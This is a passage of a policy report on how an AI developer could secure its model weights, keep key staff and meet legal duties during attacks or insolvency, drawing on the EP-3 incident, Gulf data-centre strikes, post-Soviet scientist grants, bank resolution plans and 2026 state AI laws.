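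Losing the encryption equipment did much less damage than losing the computers, because its designers had assumed that an enemy would one day capture it. Erasing the keys made the devices almost useless for reading protected messages. The National Security Agency and its partners replaced nearly all the keys that China might have obtained within 15 hours. Replacing the worldwide key for the GPS navigation system took 11 days, because it had 250,000 users. The investigators' summary, published as The Intercept's *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment* (2017), recommended treating all secret equipment this way, to protect the information even if the machine was lost.

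New keys could not protect messages sent before the collision. China could have read American traffic from 31 March and 1 April if it had recorded the messages and pieced together the torn keys. Similarly, someone who copies encrypted model weights today could decrypt them if the old key leaks years later, even if the developer has since changed it.

### Strikes on cloud data centres in the Gulf

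On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed close enough to a third data centre, in Bahrain, to damage it. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

AWS divides each region into at least three zones so that others can take over if one fails. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. All the zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of each other, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). That separation protects against a fire in one building, but a country with drones can hit several zones at once. The sites' fences, guards and cameras were meant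 to keep out intruders. AWS left customers to arrange their own backups in other regions, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. By early May, MongoDB, a database company, was telling its customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that they could neither move nor back up anything in Bahrain. In September AWS acknowledged that data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the zones in the Emirates, could not be recovered (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). It said most customers had moved out before then. Customers in Bahrain had about a month between the first strike and the failure of the second zone, and those who copied their data elsewhere in that time lost little.

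Evidence for the later attacks is weaker. An unnamed source told the Financial Times that an Iranian strike had damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain around the start of April, and Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company it did not name (Pattanaik (2026), in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai (bne IntelliNews (2026), in *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*). In July the Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main infrastructure in Bahrain, but *Renewed Attack* found no independent confirmation.

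The Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site in March because AWS runs systems for the US military. The military uses AWS for an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected that version (*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*). In the updates Markovic quotes, AWS did not specify what kinds of data customers lost, so it is unclear whether they lost any weights. A developer's model may make a data centre a target even if the developer has no staff in the country and rents only part of the building.

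### Deleting weights at a threatened site

A developer may want to delete weights to stop an attacker from taking one site's copy, or to destroy the model altogether. To protect one site, it needs to know about every copy there, including backups, older versions, compressed versions and copies engineers have saved to local disks. To destroy the model, it also needs to know about every copy held by cloud hosts, customers and governments. If it misses one, it may lose the ability to study or repair a model that somebody else can still run.

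The developer needs an accurate list of all copies of the weights before an emergency, because nobody will have time to search thousands of machines during one. It could scan its storage every week for files that match known weights. The scan would miss copies on machines the developer doesn't control, so the list should also record every delivery to a partner and whether the partner has agreed to delete its copy on request.

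Encryption can make emergency deletion much faster, because only the key has to be erased. Overwriting a 2-terabyte model on a disk that writes 1 gigabyte a second takes about 33 minutes, slightly longer than the EP-3 crew had in the air, while erasing a 128-bit key takes a moment. Someone who then tried a trillion keys a second would need, on average, about five billion billion years to find the right one.

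Destroying the key is enough only if:

- every copy of the weights at the site is encrypted, including temporary files;
- nobody who captures the disks can get another copy of the key;
- the encryption software had no serious flaw;
- the servers are off, because a running model's weights are decrypted in memory.

A server's memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but some servers also save working files to disk. The developer would have to test in advance whether the model can still be recovered, preferably by asking specialists to try it on a discarded server.

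Each site should have its own encryption key, so that destroying that key makes only that site's copies of the weights unreadable. If the developer keeps a spare key in another city, it can restore access after a false alarm by sending the site a copy. But the spare has to be secure, since anyone with both the spare and the captured disks can read the weights.

A developer could set out who may act in each situation as follows:

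| Situation | What to do | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff must leave, and a tested copy exists elsewhere | Shut down the servers and destroy the site's key | Two people on shift, without waiting for headquarters |
| Staff must leave the only site with a copy | Take out an encrypted disk if there is time, then destroy the site's key | The same two people, following a rule agreed in advance on whether loss or capture is worse |
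| The company wants to delete the model everywhere | Stop all copying and check the list of copies before deleting anything | The board and an outside key holder, after a waiting period |

The people on site need authority to act alone because an attack may cut them off from headquarters. Their authority should cover only their own site, so that a forged message or a panicking employee cannot lead to the loss of the whole model. For the same reason, the system should not erase the last known copy of a key unless the outside holder agrees.

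False orders are a particular danger in a boardroom dispute. One faction could falsely tell engineers that a site was under threat to get them to destroy the copy of the weights controlled by the other faction. Staff should therefore check any order from outside the site by calling a number they already have, and should be able to lock the servers while they check. Whether a failed developer should delete its models at all is a separate policy question.

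Staff also need to practise destroying keys. They could destroy the key to a worthless test file on a real server twice a year, once with the network disconnected and once with the usual supervisor absent. The plan should list what must keep working until the end, such as door controls, phones and access logs. Otherwise staff could repeat the EP-3 crew's mistake and disable something they still need.

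### Protecting and moving staff

No frontier developer is known to have published a plan for evacuating the people who run and secure its models. Developers may have private plans, as many large companies do, and would have good reason to keep routes and names secret. They also rent much of their computing power, so many people at a threatened site would work for the cloud provider and follow its evacuation plan.

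Developers may not yet have many staff in the most exposed places. OpenAI had planned to be the first tenant of a huge data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi but had not signed a lease by mid-September 2026, according to unnamed sources in a news report reposted on a web forum (BenLurkin, 2026, *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone*).

Moving people is harder than moving weights. When Russia invaded, Ukraine barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving the country, so many of the engineers who looked after its data could not go abroad with it. Staff may also refuse to leave without their families. A developer that needs certain people to run a model should therefore base deputies for them at another site rather than rely on flying everyone out.

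The Navy's plan put the crew's safety ahead of destroying secrets, and a developer should do the same. If staff can destroy the site's key remotely, nobody has to stay behind to do it. The developer also has to prepare for an employee who does not get out. China held the EP-3 crew for 11 days, and nine of them had never been trained to handle detention and questioning. A detained engineer might know passwords, the names of the other key holders and the location of the backups. As soon as the developer loses contact with the engineer, it should cancel their access and replace any key they could reveal. It can do this within hours only if people at another site are authorised to make the changes.

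## Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

A developer can move its weights or destroy a key, but it cannot move or destroy what its staff know. The United States and its allies faced this problem on a much larger scale when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Between 30,000 and 75,000 senior scientists had worked on Soviet missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the successor states could no longer pay them properly. Foreign governments paid thousands of these scientists to do civilian research without leaving their own countries.

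### Life in the closed cities

Ten closed cities formed the core of the Soviet nuclear weapons industry. According to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, about 760,000 people lived in them and 122,000 worked in the main nuclear enterprises. The cities did not appear on any map, and people needed a pass to enter and official permission to leave, according to Tikhonov's *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (2001). In return, residents had higher pay, better food and usually free housing. The cities stayed fenced off after 1991, but residents lost most of these privileges, and nuclear experts went months or longer without pay.

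In October 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of a leading weapons institute, killed himself, and his note gave shame as part of the reason. His staff had not been paid for five months and earned only about $30 a month when they were paid, according to Weiner (2011), in *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*. Tikhonov surveyed five of the nuclear cities and three missile enterprises. In the nuclear cities, more than 62 per cent of employees earned under $50 a month, 58 per cent of experts had second jobs and 14 per cent wanted to work abroad, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Study Commissioned by the Non-Proliferation Project* (2001). In the missile enterprises, 21 per cent said they would work in another country's military industry. The guards presumably depended on the same strained state budget, so they also had reasons to leave or take bribes.

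Few weapons scientists are known to have tried to sell their skills. In 1992 the authorities took a group of missile experts from the city of Miass off a plane that was about to leave Moscow for North Korea. Tikhonov knew of no other attempt by a large group. Igor Domaradskij, a former director at the Obolensk biological institute, wrote in his memoir that he had offered his services to the Chinese embassy in March 1992 because he was desperate for work. About 300 people from the Soviet biological weapons organisation emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want such weapons, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

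Specialists could also pass on their knowledge without emigrating. In July 1998, Russia cited national security when it closed a training course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg (Parrish and Robinson, 2000).

### Nunn-Lugar and Project Sapphire

The main American response was the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, usually called Nunn-Lugar after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who championed it. Between 1992 and 2001 Congress authorised more than $3 billion for the Defense Department to help Russia and six other former Soviet republics secure and eliminate weapons, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2001). The programme paid to dismantle weapons and protect materials, and related efforts tried to find work for weapons scientists.

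One of its best-known operations began in 1993, when Vitaly Mette, who ran a metallurgical plant in Kazakhstan, offered to sell about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to Andy Weber, an American diplomat. Moscow had apparently forgotten the uranium. It was fuel for a submarine project that had ended in 1981, according to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*. Weber and a nuclear engineer inspected it in March 1994 and found it was more than 90 per cent enriched, making it suitable for bombs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* (1995) called the building that held it "ill-protected".

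The United States bought the uranium, and in November 1994 three military transport aircraft flew it to Oak Ridge, Tennessee. NTI's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* gives the amount as 581 kilograms, enough for about 25 bombs of the type dropped on Hiroshima, according to Frontline's *Project Sapphire*. American technicians later diluted it into fuel for civilian use under international inspection.

The operation took more than a year from Mette's offer, even though both governments wanted it to succeed. It also depended on whom Mette chose to sell to. If Moscow really had lost track of the uranium, nobody there would have noticed if he had sold it to someone else.

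### Grants for staying at home

In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which would pay weapons scientists for peaceful research in their own institutes. A similar centre followed in Kyiv. Bringing the scientists to the United States would have been simpler in some ways, but the physicist Roald Sagdeev called the idea unworkable in Government Executive's *Avoiding Armageddon* (1999), saying the Russian government would never have let people in such sensitive jobs work for the Americans. The United States also feared that some of them would be spies.

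GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) explains how the grants worked. A team of scientists proposed a project, such as a cancer drug or a way to clean up pollution, and their own government had to approve it. American officials and scientists then checked its merit and whether it could help anyone build weapons. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that would launch several satellites at once because it could also have carried several warheads. They preferred teams in which at least half the members were senior weapons scientists. Once a team had filed its quarterly reports, the centre paid each member directly, so the money did not pass through an institute that might have owed money to others.

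Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average wage was about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. Few worked on the projects full time, and in 2000 three-quarters of those on American-funded projects worked 100 days or fewer. Part-time grants could still make a large difference to a family's income, since 50 days' work paid at least $1,000, while someone on $50 a month earned $600 a year.

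By March 2001 the two centres had received $328.5 million for projects, almost half of it from the United States. They had employed about 21,000 senior scientists, or between 28 and 70 per cent of the total, depending on the estimate used. The funding came to roughly $15,600 per senior scientist, including equipment, overheads and the pay of junior colleagues. The centres did not reach some of the most worrying people, who worked at four biological weapons institutes under Russia's defence ministry that had never submitted a proposal.

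The centres could check only the work they paid for. They visited each project at least once but had to give 20 to 35 days' notice, and they had no right to ask what scientists did on days when they weren't working on a funded project. The State Department said that monitoring every scientist would be impractical, and that it kept in touch with past and present grant holders in other ways.

### Ball and Gerber's survey

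*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) provides the best-known evidence on whether the grants worked. Deborah Yarsike Ball was an analyst at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and Theodore Gerber was a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin. They surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied without success and 38 per cent had never applied.

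About one in five of the scientists surveyed said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The proportion was 12 per cent among those with Western grants and 25 per cent among the rest, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, an account of a lecture Ball gave in December 2004. (Each group was half the sample, so these figures imply 18.5 per cent overall. The lecture gave 21 per cent, so Ball probably calculated the figures on slightly different bases.) Older scientists, women and people living near Moscow were less willing to go. Experience of weapons research made no difference.

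The survey cannot establish Ball's conclusion that "the programs work". Scientists who win Western grants probably have stronger records and more Western contacts than other scientists, and they may have preferred working in the West to working for a state like North Korea even without the grants. Comparing them with rejected applicants would partly address this problem, because both groups wanted Western money. However, there were only about 70 rejected applicants, and the lecture's figures combine them with people who never applied. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, an earlier summary of the research, offers a better argument for Ball's conclusion: Russian grants made no difference to scientists' willingness to work for such states. Russian grants presumably went to successful scientists too, so success alone does not explain why Western grantees were less willing, although foreign contacts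 still might.

The answers also record only what people told an interviewer. Someone who would consider a job in Iran may never get an offer, or may turn it down, while anyone already negotiating with Iran had a strong reason to deny any interest. According to a White House assessment of the programme, Ball did the work under contract to the State Department office that managed the grants. If grant holders guessed who was paying for the survey, they had a reason to give reassuring answers.

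The survey also missed the scientists who mattered most, those in the institutes of Russia's nuclear ministry. The ministry would not let the researchers in, so they questioned scientists elsewhere whose fields could be relevant to weapons. An average also matters less here than in most surveys. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, pointed out that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave the Soviet Union the secrets of the first atomic bombs, could do serious damage. A grant programme could therefore halve the number of willing scientists and still fail because one of them left.

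### Criticism of the grants

The harshest findings concern two programmes that the US Energy Department ran alongside the science centres. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined payments to 6,453 people on 97 projects. More than half, 3,472, did not claim any experience with weapons of mass destruction, and they received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid. The 6,453 also included 972 people born in 1970 or later, who were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Some of them may also be among the 3,472.

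Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes that the auditors contacted said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. John Dingell, who chaired the House committee on energy, said this raised the question of whether the United States had "perversely funded a younger generation" of weapons scientists (Bellona, 2008). The Energy Department accepted that it needed better records but rejected the recommendation to reassess whether the programme was still necessary. Officials at Lawrence Livermore argued that age should not matter, because older colleagues pass on what they know.

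Ball and Gerber's data partly support the Livermore officials, since younger scientists were more willing to go abroad. Younger scientists were also less likely to feel a social responsibility for their work, according to *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a later paper on the same 602 people. But a young physicist who has never worked on a bomb is a risk only if somebody teaches him to build one, and a grant that persuades him to join a weapons institute makes that more likely.

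The second programme, which began in 1998, tried to create civilian jobs in the closed cities. By the end of 2000 it had spent $15.9 million, about 70 per cent of it in the United States, and employed about 370 people. The Energy Department attributed the American share to start-up costs. Russian officials told GAO that most of the scientists who received the money were still working on Russian weapons and receiving a Russian salary. The science centres' agreements did not forbid this either.

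That criticism is fair if the purpose was to shrink the Russian arsenal. But Russia intended to keep thousands of nuclear weapons regardless of what the Americans funded, and Tikhonov warned in the report that losing skilled staff could make those weapons less safe. An institute that held secrets and couldn't pay its staff would have been more dangerous than a solvent one. This argument for funding weakened as Russia's economy recovered. By 2007 a senior Russian atomic official was telling the auditors that the scientists no longer posed a risk, but the Energy Department still had no criteria for deciding when to end the funding.

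Weiner puts American spending on the scientists from 1991 to 2008 at more than $1.2 billion, and judges the results mixed. The programmes created few permanent jobs, mainly, she argues, because three government departments each defined success to suit themselves. But she says the grants provided all or most of some scientists' income in the worst years and kept some institutes running.

Nobody can say how many scientists would have left without the grants, because other things also kept them from leaving. Police stopped the experts from Miass at a Moscow airport. The closed cities still had fences and required passes, and many scientists felt a duty to their country.

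### Comparing them with AI staff

The science centres' method of payment would suit a collapsing developer. An outside fund could pay the safety-critical staff directly, which would keep their wages out of the company's accounts and probably out of its creditors' reach. The fund would have to exist before the collapse. The Moscow centre took about two years to get from its founding agreement to its first projects, and scientists on Energy Department projects often waited three months to a year for their money.

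Paying AI staff enough to stay is much harder. A Russian physicist stayed for $22 a day because it was more than five times the average wage and he had few other legal offers, while Disney expects to spend about $2.7 million on each of the people it hired from Character.AI. But offers like Disney's also make it less likely that an unemployed AI engineer will sell secrets to a hostile government to feed a family. The danger for a developer is that its staff will take good jobs elsewhere and leave nobody to guard the weights.

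A developer needs to keep only some of its staff, and for less than a decade. At Disney's figure of about $900,000 per person per year, keeping 20 people for the three months it might take to sell a bankrupt company would cost about $4.5 million. Failed banks already use retention pay in a similar way. Some staff would still refuse to stay, because they disliked the new management or because a rival wanted them immediately. A part-time arrangement like the science centres' might persuade a few of them, if their new employer agreed to lend them back for a day or two a week.

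Project Sapphire is a poorer guide to handling the weights themselves. Flying the uranium to Tennessee removed it from Kazakhstan, and diluting it made it useless for bombs. A developer can't remove or disable a copy of its weights that somebody else has already made. Anyone who stole the uranium would also have needed specialists to turn it into a weapon, so keeping those specialists at home gave some protection even if the material went missing. Running stolen weights doesn't take such rare skills, so paying a developer's staff to stay can help prevent theft but does little to stop a thief from using the copy.

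## Bank resolution plans and what AI law requires

Keeping safety-critical staff through a collapse takes money and someone with authority to spend it, and a failing AI developer may have neither. Large banks have a similar problem because their customers can try to withdraw most of their money within days, so governments make the banks plan for their own failure. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can also take over a failed bank, pay its staff and sell it. The AI laws passed so far mostly require developers to publish safety documents and report incidents.

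### What a resolution plan contains

A resolution plan, often called a living will, sets out how to wind a bank down without a panic or a public bailout. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the largest US banking groups to write such plans for the FDIC and the Federal Reserve. A separate FDIC rule covers large insured banks.

Planners start with the bank's critical functions, the services whose sudden loss would harm people outside the bank, such as processing payments. They then work out what each function depends on. A payments team in one subsidiary may rely on a data centre in a second and a payroll office in a third. These shared services have to continue even if the subsidiary that owns them fails, so some banks put the services in a separate company with enough cash to run for several months.

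Suppliers often have a contractual right to cancel when a customer becomes insolvent. Banks try to negotiate terms that keep the supplier working as long as someone pays it. The law also requires most suppliers to get the FDIC's consent before canceling during the first 90 days after the FDIC takes over a failed bank as receiver. A bank's resolution plan also identifies the employees each critical function needs and explains how the bank would persuade them to stay.

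If the FDIC and the Federal Reserve jointly find that a banking group's resolution plan is not credible, the group has to correct it. If it doesn't, the regulators can demand more capital, restrict its growth and eventually order it to sell parts of its business. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banking groups, including Wells Fargo. Wells Fargo's revised plan also fell short, so in December they barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank companies until it fixed the plan, which it did within months.

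### Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank mainly served technology start-ups and their investors. On Wednesday 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday and asked for another $100 billion on Friday. California's banking regulator closed the bank that morning and put the FDIC in charge.

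The FDIC quickly offered the bank's roughly 8,500 employees 45 days of work at one and a half times their salary, Reuters reported. It needed people who knew the bank's loans, computer systems and customers. On Monday it opened a bridge bank, a temporary bank run by the FDIC, and moved all the deposits and nearly all the assets there. It appointed Tim Mayopoulos, a former head of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, as chief executive. It also told suppliers that their contracts had moved to the bridge bank and that they had to keep working.

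Two weeks later First Citizens agreed to buy most of the business. The FDIC first estimated the cost to its deposit insurance fund at $20 billion. Banks pay regular premiums into the fund, so the money was available before anyone knew which bank would need it.

The extra pay helped keep the bank running until the sale, but it did not retain the staff for long. In April, about a month after the failure, HSBC hired more than 40 of Silicon Valley Bank's employees. First Citizens sued HSBC, much as xAI sued over its departing engineer.

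### Whether the plans work

Silicon Valley Bank's rescue is weak evidence that resolution plans work. The bank had filed its first plan only in December 2022, and the FDIC had not finished reviewing it. The FDIC's legal powers, cash and experienced staff probably mattered much more.

Even with these advantages, the authorities had to improvise. The FDIC's first announcement promised customers access only to their insured deposits, up to $250,000 each, by Monday. More than 90 per cent of the bank's deposits were above that limit, and many start-ups needed the money to pay their employees. On Sunday the government used an emergency exception to guarantee all deposits. The bank also had no permanent chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, and a list of key staff is of little use when one of the most important posts is empty.

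Critics have a stronger example in Credit Suisse, which nearly failed the same month. Swiss regulators had spent years preparing a resolution plan for it, but the government instead arranged for UBS, a rival bank, to take it over. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that following the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. If officials will not use a plan in an emergency, banks may be spending a lot on documents that mainly satisfy regulators. But the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, later concluded that the Swiss authorities could have carried out the plan. On that view, the plan gave them a fallback if the takeover talks failed.

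Investors seem to take the plans seriously. The economists Nicola Cetorelli and James Traina found that large US banks paid more for funding after the requirement began, which suggests that investors thought a bailout less likely. This finding does not show that a wind-down would go smoothly.

Preparing a living will is probably useful even if nobody follows it. To write one, FTX would have had to compile the lists of employees and bank accounts that its new managers lacked.

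### Which parts an AI developer could copy

An AI developer's critical functions differ from a bank's. A bank has to keep serving customers because it holds their money. Most users of a chatbot could switch to another company's model within days, though a hospital or a software company that had built its systems around one model would need longer. A failing developer must still guard the weights, watch for copying and be able to shut the model down. Its resolution plan could therefore let the public service close while a small team looked after the encrypted weights, at a fraction of the usual cost.

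The main shared services would be payroll, the cloud accounts and the system that checks employees' logins. A developer could put these in a subsidiary with enough cash to run them for six months, as some banks do. Creditors might later argue that the cash belonged to them, so the developer would need legal advice before it got into financial trouble.

Contracts are harder to protect. No rule like the FDIC's 90-day one stops a cloud host from cutting off a developer that misses a payment, and cloud contracts commonly let the host do so. Filing for bankruptcy would generally prevent the host from cancelling because of old debts, but the developer would have no such protection before filing and would have to pay for anything it used afterwards. Hosts also usually delete the data in a closed account after a set period, so a developer could lose its own copy of a model while copies at other companies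 survived.

The developer can reduce this danger cheaply by negotiating with its host in advance. Storing a 2-terabyte model costs less than $100 a month at ordinary cloud prices, far less than the chips that run it. A host might reasonably refuse to provide chips for free but agree to keep the encrypted files and access logs for 90 days after a missed payment.

The FDIC's terms for staff would also be affordable. If 20 people usually earned what Disney expects to pay Character.AI's former staff, paying them one and a half times that rate for 45 days would cost about $3.3 million. But AI researchers often receive much of their pay in shares, which a collapse may make worthless. If the extra half applied only to salary, it might replace little of what they had lost.

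The largest difference is that no US agency has the FDIC's power to take over a failed AI developer and run it. Commerce was able to stop Anthropic within hours from offering two models, but its order put no one in charge of guarding them. There is also no counterpart to the deposit insurance fund, so a developer would have to pay for the first weeks of a collapse from its own cash, a loan or a buyer's advance, such as the $7.5 million Character.AI received from Disney. A buyer that provides the money can set conditions before any court is involved.

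### Duties on weight security and incidents

Four sets of rules come closest to requiring this kind of preparation. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Those that do not sign it must show compliance another way (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026).

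| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | METR's template based mainly on the Code includes encryption and insider controls | Developer must publish and follow its own practices | Same as California | Same as California, from 2028 |
| Theft of weights | Probably reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
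| Usual deadline for a report | Two days for severe damage to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Succession | None in Zhang and colleagues' summary | None | None in the framework and reporting rules | Three named contacts, but no succession plan |
| Wind-down or sale | None in Zhang and colleagues' summary | None | None in the framework and reporting rules | New filing when a model changes owner, but no wind-down plan |

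The three state laws use nearly the same wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its main duties to a "large frontier developer", one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. "Unreleased" probably means unpublished, which would include the weights behind a paid service such as ChatGPT.

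SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A developer can choose its own protections, provided it describes them in a published framework and follows it. The state does not approve the framework first, whereas bank regulators can reject a resolution plan because it would not work. SB 53 still helps in a collapse because it makes the published framework binding. If the framework required two people to be involved in opening the weights, a new manager who dropped that rule to save money could break the law.

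The reporting rule is much weaker. A developer must tell the state about theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them, only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an engineer copies a frontier model on the day he resigns and the company finds out a week later, the company does not have to report the theft alone, because nobody has been hurt. If someone uses the copy in a deadly attack a year later, the state will learn of the theft too late to help recover the copy. Separate rules cover harm from a catastrophic risk, and a developer must tell the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if it finds that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

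New York's act was originally stricter. An account in the National Law Review, apparently of the act before its amendment, lists theft, unauthorised access and accidental release of weights as reportable incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is closer to California's law and includes its condition about death or injury.

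The narrower rule could spare a regulator hundreds of reports about harmless mistakes, because employees fairly often open files they should not. But a confirmed copy of frontier weights outside the company should be rare enough to report every time. OpenAI itself seems to accept a broader rule. Its 2026 proposal for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would require companies to report unauthorised access to sensitive weights and does not mention injury. However, it describes these reports as covering incidents with deployed models, so the theft of an unreleased model might not count. None of its seven minimum requirements concerns succession or wind-down, and the federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

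The EU deadlines are shorter for some incidents. Zhang and colleagues describe the Code because they want China to require similar safety frameworks, and they say they are more interested in preventing disasters than in responding to them. A plan for a developer's collapse is a response measure, so the Code may cover the subject even though their summary does not mention it. METR's template provides for assigning responsibility for each risk and preparing to respond to serious incidents. Both would help a developer in a crisis, provided the people it had named still worked there.

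### When a model changes owner

Illinois goes furthest on succession and sales. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency every year. The statement must name a main contact, a second and a third, and a private company must also list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it. The developer must file again when ownership of a frontier model changes.

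The three contacts would give officials someone to call if a developer collapsed. But they only have to answer the government's questions, and the law does not require them to have access to the weights or authority to shut a model down. All three could also resign at the same time. The agency learns who the new owner is but has no power under these provisions to refuse the sale. The fine for a missing statement is $1,000 a day, so a buyer that filed a month late would owe about $30,000.

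Illinois is also the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, an outside auditor must check each year whether a large developer has complied with the rules on frameworks. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including the authority it gives to the senior staff responsible. An auditor could ask during this review who would replace the head of security, but the law does not require the company to have a replacement in mind.

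A sale could remove a model from much of this regulation. The three laws define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. Read literally, this excludes a buyer that only runs the model. A buyer that trained the model further might qualify, because the laws also count the computing used for the original training. Even that buyer might avoid the duties of a large developer. A company formed to buy the assets, as Smirks and Pangs was for Character.AI, has no revenue from the previous year, and its affiliates may have too little to reach the $500 million threshold.

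The seller could also escape the main duties while it still held the weights. If its revenue fell below $500 million in 2027, it would no longer count as large in 2028. The revenue test spares small companies that pose little risk, but a shrinking developer can have few staff and still hold a very capable model. California's technology department must review the definitions every year from 2027, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law. To fix this problem, the department could recommend that the duties apply to whoever owns the model until the owner deletes it or publishes the weights.

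These laws do not treat a developer's failure as a catastrophe in itself. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a fall in share value does not count as damage, so a collapse could cost investors hundreds of billions of dollars without meeting the definition. The exclusion makes sense in a safety law, but it means regulators cannot intervene on the basis of a developer's financial trouble alone.

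New York put its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, the same agency that closed Signature Bank two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The department therefore has staff who know how to take over a failing company over a weekend. The RAISE Act's framework and reporting rules give the AI office reports, but no comparable power to take over a failing developer. BillTrack50, which tracks legislation, puts the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which would do little to deter a company that has run out of money.

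### What investors learn about key people

US securities law requires a company that wants to sell shares to the US public to disclose the main risks to its business in a registration statement. Technology companies routinely list the loss of important employees among these risks. Tesla, for example, states in its annual reports that it is highly dependent on Elon Musk.

Anthropic's filing for a share listing was still confidential in June 2026, so investors could not yet read what it had told the regulator about key people. A company that files confidentially must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. A filing from Anthropic or OpenAI would almost certainly mention the competition for researchers and might name a founder whose departure would hurt the company.

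Such a disclosure would be useful but limited, because it is meant to help investors price the shares and would probably concentrate on founders and leading researchers. The people who administer the weight storage matter more to security but may not appear in it. Publishing their names would also help anyone who wanted to bribe or recruit them. A regulator could instead ask for the names in confidence, as the FDIC does when it asks a bank about its key staff.

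### Reviewing a foreign buyer

The US government has some power over who buys a failing company. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews deals that could give foreigners control of an American business. It also reviews smaller investments that would give foreigners access to sensitive technology or personal data. It can negotiate conditions or ask the president to block a deal.

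iRobot, the American maker of Roomba vacuum cleaners, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and planned to hand itself over to its main Chinese supplier, Shenzhen PICEA Robotics. On 20 January 2026 the government told the court that a CFIUS review could affect the timing, terms and completion of the deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roomba Maker Bankruptcy Deal May Pose Security Risk, US Says* (2026). The hearing on iRobot's plan was two days away. Two members of Congress had already warned that the sale could give a foreign owner sensitive technology and a way to spy on Americans.

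In November, before iRobot's bankruptcy began, a subsidiary of its supplier PICEA bought $191 million of iRobot's debt. This put PICEA in a strong position by making it a major creditor as well. A foreign company interested in an AI developer could do the same, so officials who wait for a bankruptcy auction may find that this company is already likely to win. A developer could require its lenders to get its consent before selling its debt, though it might not be able to insist if it badly needed the loan.

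The CFIUS process could delay a sale. It can take 105 days in full: 45 for the review, 45 for an investigation and 15 for the president to decide. Character.AI expected to complete its sales about 80 days after filing for bankruptcy. A frontier developer would need to keep its guards, monitors and engineers for the extra weeks or start the review before filing for bankruptcy. CFIUS also has no authority over an American buyer, however badly that buyer protects its computers.

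### Jupiter Systems and its receiver

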